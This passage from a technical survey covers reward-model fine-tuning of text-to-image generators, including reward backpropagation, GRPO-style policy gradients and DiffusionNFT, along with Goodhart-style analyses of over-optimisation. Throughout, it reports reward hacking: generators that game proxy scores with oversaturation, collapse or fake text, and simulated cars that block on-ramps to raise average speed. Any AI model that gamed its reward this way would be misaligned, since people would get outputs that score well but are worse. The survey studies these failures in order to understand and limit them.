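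Training only the last step still changes the whole image because all the sampling steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by applying the LoRA during only part of sampling. With DRaFT-1, which backpropagates through only the last step, they had to apply the LoRA for at least 10 to 20 steps before the images changed much.

### The speed results of 2023

Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than the policy gradient method DDPO on the LAION aesthetic score. With n = 2, DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL or DRaFT-1 and used roughly 10% more computation than DRaFT-1. A small run took an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips.

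The figure of 200 comes from one easy task, the 45 animal prompts, and measures how fast the proxy reward rose. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Gains on one reward model also only partly carried over to another. Training on HPSv2 with DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, whereas training on PickScore raised it by 0.018, even though the two reward models share a backbone.

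Sometimes the gains were real. After a longer training run on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time. The trained generator also tended to add detail when prompted for a simple drawing.

### Reaching the early steps

The early sampling steps determine the image's layout, but ReFL and DRaFT-LV don't backpropagate gradients to them. AlignProp, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, was an early attempt to train these steps. When they backpropagated through all the steps, their generator began producing the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They then switched to backpropagating through a random number of final steps, from 0 to 50, for each update. They described the collapse as over-optimisation, whereas in Clark's experiments backpropagating through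 every step gave lower rewards. Both problems can occur, depending on the reward and the settings.

*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao et al., 2024), from the group behind HPSv2, addresses the nested gradient with a method called DRTune. DRTune puts a stop-gradient on the input to the denoising network at every step. This removes all the nested terms and keeps the direct ones, so the gradient can reach an early step without passing through the later networks. DRTune trains about a tenth of the steps at a time, spaced evenly along the run, and scores a one-step guess taken near the end.

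Adding the same stop-gradient allowed DRaFT with all steps to learn, which it had failed to do in this set-up, and roughly halved the number of updates AlignProp needed. This is good evidence that the nested products caused the problem and that early steps are trainable.

Wu and colleagues then trained with each method for two hours on four A100 GPUs. On HPSv2.1, DRTune reached 0.406, the best ReFL variant 0.394, DRaFT-LV 0.390 and AlignProp 0.340. On PickScore, DRTune and ReFL practically tied. The methods differed most clearly on a reward for left-right symmetry, which depends on the layout. DRTune cut the asymmetry measure to 0.06, and no other method got below 0.72.

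### Direct-Align and SRPO

The one-step guess is blurred early in sampling, so its score is a poor guide there. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, found a way round this, which they call Direct-Align. They generate an image first, then add noise ε that they know exactly. To recover the image, they remove most of the noise using the known ε and only a small part, Δσ, using the network's prediction ε̂:

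x̂₀ = (xₜ − Δσ·ε̂ − (σₜ − Δσ)·ε) / αₜ

Suppose the mixture is 90% noise, so σₜ = 0.9 and αₜ = 0.1. The ordinary one-step guess multiplies any error in the network's prediction by 0.9/0.1 = 9. With Δσ = 0.05, the factor is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The reward model therefore gets a recognisable image even at very high noise, and the gradient still passes through the network's prediction.

Shen and colleagues also changed the reward. In Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), the reward model scores the same image twice, once with wanted words such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with unwanted words such as "CG Render". The reward is the first score minus the second. If the reward model gives higher scores to reddish images whatever the prompt, the subtraction cancels much of that bias.

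They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow model, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Ten trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts, and the table gives the share of images they rated excellent. DanceGRPO is a policy gradient method.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Excellent realism | Excellent overall | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 5.3% | – |
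| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

SRPO got by far the best human ratings without raising the HPSv2.1 score. People rated Direct-Align with the ordinary reward below the untuned generator, so the human gains came mostly from the relative reward, and supervising the early steps was not enough by itself. The comparison favours SRPO, because its control words steered training toward realism, one of the qualities the annotators rated, while the other methods used only the plain HPSv2.1 score.

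Which denoising steps receive the gradient still affects reward hacking. Using Direct-Align with PickScore, Shen and colleagues trained one generator on the noisiest quarter of the range (the early steps), one on the cleanest quarter (the late steps) and one on the full range. In each set of three images, annotators marked the one that was worst for being too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. They picked the generator trained only on late steps far more often than the other two. ReFL and DRaFT-LV also train only on late steps.

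### Shortcuts through the trajectory

*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the nested gradient. It runs the full sampler, picks two random times along the way, and replaces the path to the final image with two long leaps, each using one velocity prediction. The reward model scores the full sampler's image, and the gradient flows back through the leaps. This leaves a single nested term, which is multiplied by 0.3.

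On FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward, LeapAlign raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.308 to 0.409, compared with 0.388 for DRTune. Without the nested term it still reached 0.406, so most of its lead over DRTune came from other parts of the design. Training with LeapAlign on GenEval-style prompts raised the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.71 for DRTune and 0.72 for the policy gradient method MixGRPO. LeapAlign did worse on GenEval when it took its two timesteps only from the later half of sampling, which supports the idea that early steps matter for composition.

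A long leap can miss. The gradient then describes how to improve the real image, but the update applies it along a path that ends somewhere else. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, saw LeapAlign's reward collapse during training at moments when this gap was large. Their framework, FlowBP, starts from the observation that a flow sampler's output is just the starting noise minus a sum of steps:

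x₀ = x_N − Σ hᵢvᵢ

FlowBP-Sparse runs the sampler once without gradients and stores every velocity. It then recomputes a few of the velocities with gradients switched on and puts them back into the sum. The recomputed values equal the stored ones, so the sum still gives exactly the sampler's image. Memory grows only with the number of recomputed steps. FlowBP-Bridge adds one scaled nested term. FlowBP-Lagrange keeps LeapAlign's leaps but combines several velocities in each leap to make it more accurate.

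Wang and colleagues also used FlowBP to test what the reward model should score. ReFL and DRTune normally apply it to a one-step guess at the finished image. When it was applied to the finished image instead, with everything else the same, the HPSv2.1 score rose by 0.006 for ReFL and 0.008 for DRTune, and all four held-out scores also rose.

Their main results on FLUX.1-dev, again with HPSv2.1 as the reward, are these:

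| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.302 | 22.59 | 0.633 |
| ReFL | 0.393 | 23.69 | 0.659 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 23.63 | 0.683 |
| DRTune | 0.392 | 23.67 | 0.668 |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 23.62 | 0.674 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.408 | 23.75 | 0.682 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.412 | 23.80 | 0.688 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.413 | 23.78 | 0.699 |

Three years of work have produced a moderate improvement over ReFL. Across the three generators that Wang and colleagues tested, their best variant gained 8% to 22% more on HPSv2.1 than ReFL did. On FLUX.2-Klein, the newest of the three, ReFL slightly outperformed LeapAlign. The case for training early steps also looks weaker in these tests, because DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, beat LeapAlign and DRTune on GenEval. These runs used general prompts, which may explain why the results differ from LeapAlign's own.

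All the scores in that table are automatic, and human ratings from the SRPO study are a reason to be careful with such scores. In that study, ReFL, one of SRPO's competitors, raised PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, but people found its images less realistic. ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by only 0.009 there, compared with 0.091 in Wang and colleagues' runs on the same generator.

### What gradient access costs

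The reward has to be differentiable, which rules out human votes and GenEval's own rule-based checks of whether an image is correct. Some rewards can be rewritten in differentiable form. Clark and colleagues built a differentiable version of JPEG compression to reward images that compress well. They also used an object detector's confidence scores to add strawberries to a fruit bowl or remove people from a market. Liang and colleagues leave other non-differentiable rewards to future work.

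The reward model and its intermediate results also have to fit in memory during the backward pass. This was easy with the CLIP-based models of 2023. HPSv3 has 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the 27-billion-weight Arena model would need 54 gigabytes. Liang and colleagues still trained successfully against HPSv3. A method that needs only the score can instead run the reward model on another machine or call it through a third party's API.

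The gradient also points towards a higher score whether or not the image gets better. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image flip a classifier's answer. They take gradients from a smoothed version of the reward model. Clark and colleagues deliberately produced something close to such an attack. They replaced the preference model with an ordinary image classifier and rewarded the generator for pictures that the classifier labelled "cat", while the prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like fur.

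## Training the generator from scores alone

Policy gradient methods train the generator without differentiating the reward model. They generate images, score them, and update the generator to make the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. The reward can therefore come from anything that returns a number, such as a program that counts objects. But each image provides only one score, whereas reward backpropagation gets a derivative for every pixel value, so policy gradient methods usually need many more images.

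### Denoising as a series of decisions

To make an image more likely, a policy gradient method has to know how likely it was in the first place. For a diffusion model this is hard to compute, because many paths through the noise can end at the same image. In DDPO, Black and colleagues avoided the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

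- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image xₜ.
- The action is the next, slightly less noisy image xₜ₋₁.
- The reward is r(x₀, c) after the last step and zero before that.

The probability of a single step is easy to compute if the sampler adds fresh noise. The network's prediction determines the average next image, μ, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation s. The logarithm of the probability is then

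log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / 2s² + constant

and the policy gradient, with the sum running over all the steps, is

∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

The reward only multiplies the derivative of the log-probability. Suppose that at some step the network proposes 0.50 for one pixel, the added noise moves it to 0.58, and the noise's standard deviation s is 0.1. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the proposal is (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.1², or 8. A positive multiplier moves the proposal up towards 0.58, and a negative one moves it down, whether or not that pixel affected the score. Over many images, the changes unrelated to the score tend to cancel, while the useful ones add up.

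Raw scores work poorly as multipliers. HPSv2 scores, for example, are nearly always positive, so training would reinforce the steps that produced nearly every image, good or bad. Black and colleagues instead kept a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, subtracted the mean from each score, and divided by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive only for images that score above the prompt's running mean.

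### Reusing images

Generating images is expensive, so it helps to get several updates out of each batch. After the first update, however, the generator is no longer the one that made the images. DDPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, which compares a step's probability under the current generator with its probability under the generator that took it:

ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

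The correction becomes unreliable when the two generators differ a lot. DDPO therefore borrows clipping from an older algorithm, PPO, and maximises this quantity for each step, where A is the advantage:

min( ρₜA, clip(ρₜ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A )

With A = 1 and δ = 0.2, the quantity stops growing once the step is 1.2 times as probable as before, so there is no longer any gradient pushing it further. With A = −1, the push stops at 0.8. Black and colleagues found that they needed a far smaller δ than is usual in reinforcement learning, 0.0001. They generated 256 images per round and made four updates from them, which worked slightly better than one. (GRPO-Guard, a later method, corrects a bias in the ratio that weakens the clipping.)

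DDPO clearly beat reward-weighted regression, an earlier method that retrains the generator on its own images and gives the high-scoring ones more weight. It also worked with rewards that have no usable gradient, such as an image's JPEG file size. In one experiment, the chatbot LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The original generator never succeeded on the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", but it improved on this prompt when it trained on other animals and activities at the same time.

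In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained on the dolphin prompt alone, with ImageReward as the reward. DDPO changed the style of the pictures but never added a bicycle. A method that learns only from scores can't reinforce a bicycle until the generator produces one by chance. To make the samples more varied, they weakened the guidance in the early steps and emphasised random words of the prompt. Across their main experiments, this reached the same scores with about 20% fewer images.

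### Comparing images within a group

Running statistics only work if each prompt recurs often, and Black and colleagues used at most 398 prompts. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained on 1.5 million prompts in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), so they normalised scores over the whole batch instead. This compares pictures from hard prompts with pictures from easy ones. If pictures of a cat usually score 0.30 and pictures of six cats playing chess usually score 0.22, an unusually good chess picture that scores 0.25 can still get a negative advantage.

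The method now in common use is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models. It generates several images for each prompt and compares them only with each other. If a group has scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The rest works much as in DDPO, with the same ratio and clipping. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) brought the method to image generators in May 2025. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), describes the growth since then as explosive, with applications in video, speech and 3D generation.

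Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's rule-based checks and raised its score from 0.63 to 0.95. Some of what it learned carried over to new cases. After training on prompts for two to four objects, the generator drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. They also found that ten sampling steps were enough during training, though the finished generator used 40. The rougher images were still good enough to tell which samples were better, and training ran more than four times faster.

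DanceGRPO works with diffusion and flow models, for both images and video. Xue and colleagues start all the images in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. They also skip a random 40% of the denoising steps in each update. Training on only the noisiest 30% of steps gave much of the benefit, but less than training on all of them. On HunyuanVideo, DanceGRPO raised a reward model's score for motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85.

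They tried several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training separately on HPSv2.1 and on CLIP:

| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | HPSv2.1 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DDPO | No | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | Yes | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | No | 0.365 | 0.421 |

A score-only method can match reward backpropagation on the proxy reward, given enough compute. Xue and colleagues say that earlier policy gradient methods became unstable beyond about 100 prompts. This claim seems too strong, because Zhang and colleagues had already used a close relative of DDPO to train on 1.5 million prompts.

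One weakness carries over from DDPO. The reward arrives only at the end of sampling, and every step of an image gets the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. A step that ruined the layout gets full credit if later steps raised the score. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that this uniform credit helps cause reward hacking by encouraging shortcuts such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns.

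### Why flow models need added noise

The usual sampler for a flow model is deterministic after the first draw of noise, which causes two problems for GRPO. First, the importance ratio needs the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation when the sampler adds no noise. Second, GRPO learns by comparing different outcomes, and with a deterministic sampler only the starting noise can make them differ. If the whole group shared its starting noise, as in DanceGRPO, all the images would be identical.

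Both groups therefore add noise during training. Let v̂ be the predicted velocity, ε̂ the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, ε a fresh draw of noise and g its strength. A step of size Δt becomes

x_new = xₜ − Δt·v̂ − (g²Δt / 2t)·ε̂ + g√Δt·ε

The first two terms are the ordinary sampler. The third removes a little extra noise, and the fourth replaces it with fresh noise. If the steps are very small, these two balance, and the original generator produces the same distribution of images as it does with the ordinary sampler. Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning, while far too much ruined the images, so every reward was zero.

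With large steps, the balance fails. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, worked out the error. After a step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 with g = 0.7, the new image should have a noise level of 0.4. The formula leaves 0.351 of the estimated noise and adds 0.221 of fresh noise. Because the two are independent, the total is √(0.351² + 0.221²), or 0.415. Such errors build up and leave the finished training images visibly grainy, and the reward model may not rank grainy images accurately.

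Wang and Yu keep less of the estimated noise, in this example 0.333, so that the total is exactly 0.4. With PickScore as the reward, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 22.06 to 24.25 with their sampler and to 23.90 with Flow-GRPO's.

Users normally run the finished generator without the added noise, so training optimises a slightly different sampler from the one people use. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. After DDPO training on ImageReward, the generator scored 0.92 with noise and 0.84 without it, compared with 0.32 before training, so it kept most of the gain without noise. Raising the noise scale in training from 1 to 1.2 raised the scores to 1.03 and 0.92, but a scale of 1.5 was too high.

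### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes GRPO easy to use with different reward models. PickScore values are around 22 and HPSv2 values around 0.28, but after the division the advantages have the same scale, so the same learning rate can work for both. Xue and colleagues use this to combine two reward models, adding their advantages rather than their raw scores.

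The division also discards the size of the differences:

| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.281, 0.282, 0.283, 0.284 | 0.2825 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.056 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Both groups produce equally strong updates to the generator. If these are HPSv2 scores, which HPSv2's training multiplies by roughly 100, then by the Bradley-Terry formula people would prefer the best image to the worst 57% of the time in the first group and practically always in the second. The first group's difference of 0.003 could easily come from a trivial feature of the image or from grain left by the sampler, but GRPO treats it as a clear win.

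The problem probably gets worse as training goes on. The images for a prompt become more alike and their scores bunch together, as HPSv3's did during reinforcement learning, so the method magnifies smaller and smaller differences. Reward models are least reliable on small differences, since even human annotators often disagree about images of similar quality. If the scores are all equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to their denominator, which prevents this but does little when the scores are merely close.

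A simple alternative is to subtract the group's mean but divide by a standard deviation computed over many prompts. If that standard deviation were 0.05, the advantages would be −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 in the first group, and −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. Pref-GRPO, a later remedy, replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons. But dividing by the group's own standard deviation is still standard, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) includes it in its generic algorithm.

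### Training on the noising process instead

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use step probabilities. It generates finished images with any sampler and scores them. It then trains the network in nearly the same way as the original generator was trained, by adding noise to a finished image and having the network predict the velocity. The score determines whether training moves the network towards the correct prediction or away from it.

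First, the method turns each score into a number q between 0 and 1:

q = 0.5 + 0.5·clip( (score − group mean) / Z, −1, 1 )

An average image gets 0.5. Z can be a standard deviation taken over all prompts, which avoids the problem with nearly equal scores. The loss for an image with true velocity v is

q·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − q)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

where v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ. Here v_θ is the prediction of the generator in training, and v_old that of the copy that made the images. (This β sets the size of the change and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

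With β = 1, v⁺ is the new prediction and v⁻ is the new prediction reflected through the old one. Suppose the old prediction is 0 and the true velocity is 1. For an image with q = 1, the loss is smallest when the new prediction is 1. For an image with q = 0, it is smallest when the new prediction is −1, which points away from the bad image. The best prediction is 0.5 at q = 0.75 and 0 at q = 0.5, so an average image leaves the prediction unchanged.

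When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which uses the bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. The copy that makes the images also has to be updated slowly. Replacing it with the trained generator after every round gave fast early progress and then instability.

In direct comparisons on four single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT started from a much lower score, 0.24, because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the untrained generator scores 0.63. In a longer run, they trained one generator on five rewards, and its scores on three held-out reward models also rose. On one of these, ImageReward, its score rose from −0.58 to 1.49, while the untrained generator scores 0.85 with guidance.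 All of these measures are automatic.

*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path from noise to image, which lets them sample in very few steps. *OP-GRPO* (2026) extends GRPO to train on images from earlier versions of the generator, using importance ratios to correct for the difference between those versions and the current one.

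### Does withholding the gradient prevent reward hacking?

There is a good argument that training from scores alone should reduce exploitation of the reward model. The gradient shows how to change every pixel to raise the score, including changes that no person would notice or want. A score-only method can learn such a change only after the generator happens to produce an image that contains it. This is the same limitation as in the dolphin problem, except that here the generator fails to find a flaw in the reward model.

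Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation after a large comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, and people then judged images for 400 prompts. The RAFT method retrains the generator on its own highest-scoring images.

| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
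| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest proxy reward but came fourth in the human ranking. Its images were often overloaded with detail and fine-grained noise. The top two methods in that ranking trained the generator from scores alone, but so did RAFT, which diverged during training and came last.

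This is weaker evidence than it looks. ReFL raised the proxy reward much more than the other methods did, and that alone might have made its images worse. DRaFT-LV is a better comparison because it ended at nearly the same ImageReward score as the policy gradient method. However, Zhang and colleagues also trained their own generator on real pictures with the ordinary denoising loss to limit over-optimisation, and DRaFT has no such safeguard. Their generator also got worse in a way that ImageReward doesn't measure, as the skin tones of the people it drew became less varied and a measure of imbalance rose from 0.567 to 0.659.

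Generators can exploit rewards without any gradient from the reward model. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a generator to draw the right number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. The generator learned to write text resembling the number in the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. When they rewarded images that compress badly, the generator ended up producing pure noise. In a run with ImageReward as the reward, the held-out aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored images.

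The newer methods are also prone to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report very little of it with Flow-GRPO, but that result depends on a KL penalty. Without the penalty, training on GenEval reached the same score, 0.95, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. Training on PickScore without the penalty looked fine on all the held-out scores, but the model made almost the same picture from different starting noise. Wang and Yu report that higher rewards in their own results often came with excessive detail, which they describe as a way to "hack" the reward model.

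Xue and colleagues leave out the KL penalty by default, and their results depend heavily on the generator. Training on HPSv2.1 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.421 to 0.521 but lowered that of FLUX, a much stronger generator, from 0.659 to 0.561. FLUX's CLIP score also fell, even as its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372. They call images from HPSv2.1 training "oily". A plausible reason is that training on HPSv2.1 still corrects real weaknesses in an older generator, whereas a newer one has fewer left to correct and mainly becomes fitted to the reward model's quirks. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised FLUX's GenEval score to 0.687.

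The SRPO study by Shen and colleagues is the closest thing to a fair test. In it, DanceGRPO, ReFL and DRaFT-LV finished with almost equal HPSv2.1 scores. DanceGRPO trained without the reward model's gradient and used at least 20 times as much compute, but annotators rated its images excellent for realism less often than those of the other two. Withholding the gradient may well prevent some exploits, especially invisible ones, but in this study it did not produce images that people rated better at nearly the same proxy reward.

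## Why optimisation against a fixed reward model goes wrong

Papers on image generators usually speak of reward hacking when the proxy reward, which training maximises, goes up while the true reward, what people would judge the images to be worth, goes down. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a stricter definition that compares the trained model with a reference model. Write J(π, R) for the average true reward of a model π, and J(π, r) for its average proxy reward. The proxy r is hackable if

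J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximises J(π, r)

The definition also requires r and R to be positively correlated across the reference model's own outputs. Without that condition, the negative of the true reward would count as a hackable proxy, although nobody would choose it as a proxy. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. When the self-driving cars were trained to maximise it, they blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the drivers behind them never got on.

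*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inequality to image generators. By this standard, a generator whose true reward has started to fall but is still above the reference model's is not yet hacking its reward. If the share of images that annotators rated excellent stands in for the true reward, ReFL did hack its reward in the SRPO study, where it lowered that share.

### Selection picks out error

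A reward model's score is partly quality and partly error, so choosing the highest score favours both high quality and errors that raise the score. Suppose that each image's true quality and the reward model's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and that the score is their sum. Suppose also that we generate 16 images and keep the one with the highest score.

The sum of quality and error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen image has an expected proxy reward of about 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of this. The expected true quality is therefore 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the image had been chosen by true quality.

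Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error both average zero, then

expected quality = proxy × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

They call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The formula also suggests why selection gets worse during training. As the images for a prompt become more alike, their true quality varies less, but the reward model's errors may vary as much as before. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 and that of the error stays at 1, quality accounts on average for only 20% of a difference in score. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that reward hacking began earlier with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward, and that HPSv2's scores varied less within each group of images. *Power Reinforcement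 Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes a similar argument about CLIP and HPSv2.1. Both papers attribute the problem to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that choosing images by their reward score also selects for errors in the score. They generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used one of three reward models to pick the best. People then compared the chosen images with ordinary ones from the same generator.

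| Reward model that picked the image | ImageReward score | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | – |
| HPS | 0.627 | 67.2% |
| PickScore | 0.703 | 72.2% |
| ImageReward | 1.337 | 73.3% |

Choosing images with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score twice as much as choosing them with PickScore, but the human win rates were almost the same. Much of the extra rise probably came from errors in ImageReward. *Flash-BoN* (2026) found the same pattern. Choosing with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22, while choosing with HPSv3 raised it only to about 0.65. The images chosen with ImageReward also tended towards one narrow style, whatever the prompt.

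The selected images were still better than average. When errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy reward always implies a higher expected quality, though not as high as the score itself. This kind of selection wastes effort, but it can't explain why true reward falls.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

In the example above, a proxy reward of 10 most plausibly comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because a normal distribution so rarely produces a value as large as 10. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose quality is still normal but the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails. An image with a proxy reward of 10 then has an expected quality of about 0.4, and the rest is error. At a proxy reward of 20, the expected quality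 falls to about 0.2.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the proxy's error is independent of quality and has much heavier tails, the expected quality of outputs above a proxy threshold returns to the average for unselected outputs as the threshold rises. If the error is still independent but has light enough tails, expected quality keeps growing, provided quality has no upper limit. They also show that a model facing heavy-tailed errors can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, so a KL penalty would be poor protection.

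They tested two language reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They did not test image reward models such as PickScore and HPSv2. Both of these measure the similarity of two vectors, which has a maximum, so their scores cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee good results, however, because real errors are not independent of quality. A reward model can be right on average at every level of quality and still make much larger errors on mediocre images than on excellent ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre images. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence explains why true reward fell in Gao's experiments, where the outputs with the largest errors may also have been bad.

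Other errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks every output correctly, so optimising against it is safe. The size of the errors therefore matters less than whether they favour the outputs that optimisation moves towards.

### Moving away from the training data

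When we pick the best of several images, they all come from the original generator. Fine-tuning can produce images that the original generator would almost never make, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

Suppose an image's true quality is 2s − s², where s is its colour saturation. Quality rises until s = 1 and then falls. If annotators only compared images with s between 0 and 0.5, a straight line with a slope of 1.5 fits the data almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99. A reward model that has learned this line keeps adding 1.5 points per unit of saturation beyond that range, so a generator trained on it will push saturation past s = 1. The score keeps rising, but at s = 2 the images are no better than colourless ones, and at s = 3 they are much worse.

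This reward model would do very well on the usual test, held-out pairs from its own data set. It also meets both parts of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it correlates with true quality at first and yet is hackable. If annotators compared a few images at s = 1 and s = 2, a reward model retrained on those comparisons could learn that the line bends, but a frozen one never gets them.

Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in text generation and call it extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit.

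Laidlaw and colleagues found that in all five settings they tested, including the traffic simulator and a language model, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, but the correlation broke down once they trained on the proxy alone. In the language model experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the small one lowered the large one's score from 16.4 to 9.2. They had no model trained on the large one for comparison, because enough optimisation could hack that reward model too.

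Their language model and simulators are very different from image generators, but He and colleagues give the same explanation for reward hacking in images.

### Small changes that move the score a lot

A reward model's scores can also be wrong for images that look ordinary. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour image, where each value is between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 786,432 × 0.001 / 255, or about 3.1, but the change to the image is too small to see.

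If the steps go in random directions instead, they mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.0035, so the right direction is nearly 900 times as effective. Over very small changes, a real reward model behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and its gradient points in the right direction. Kim and Sim base their comparison between reward hacking and adversarial attacks on this.

In the cat experiment by Clark and colleagues, the gradient from a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changed a generator's weights instead of single pixels. The generator learned to give other animals cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies heavily on texture.

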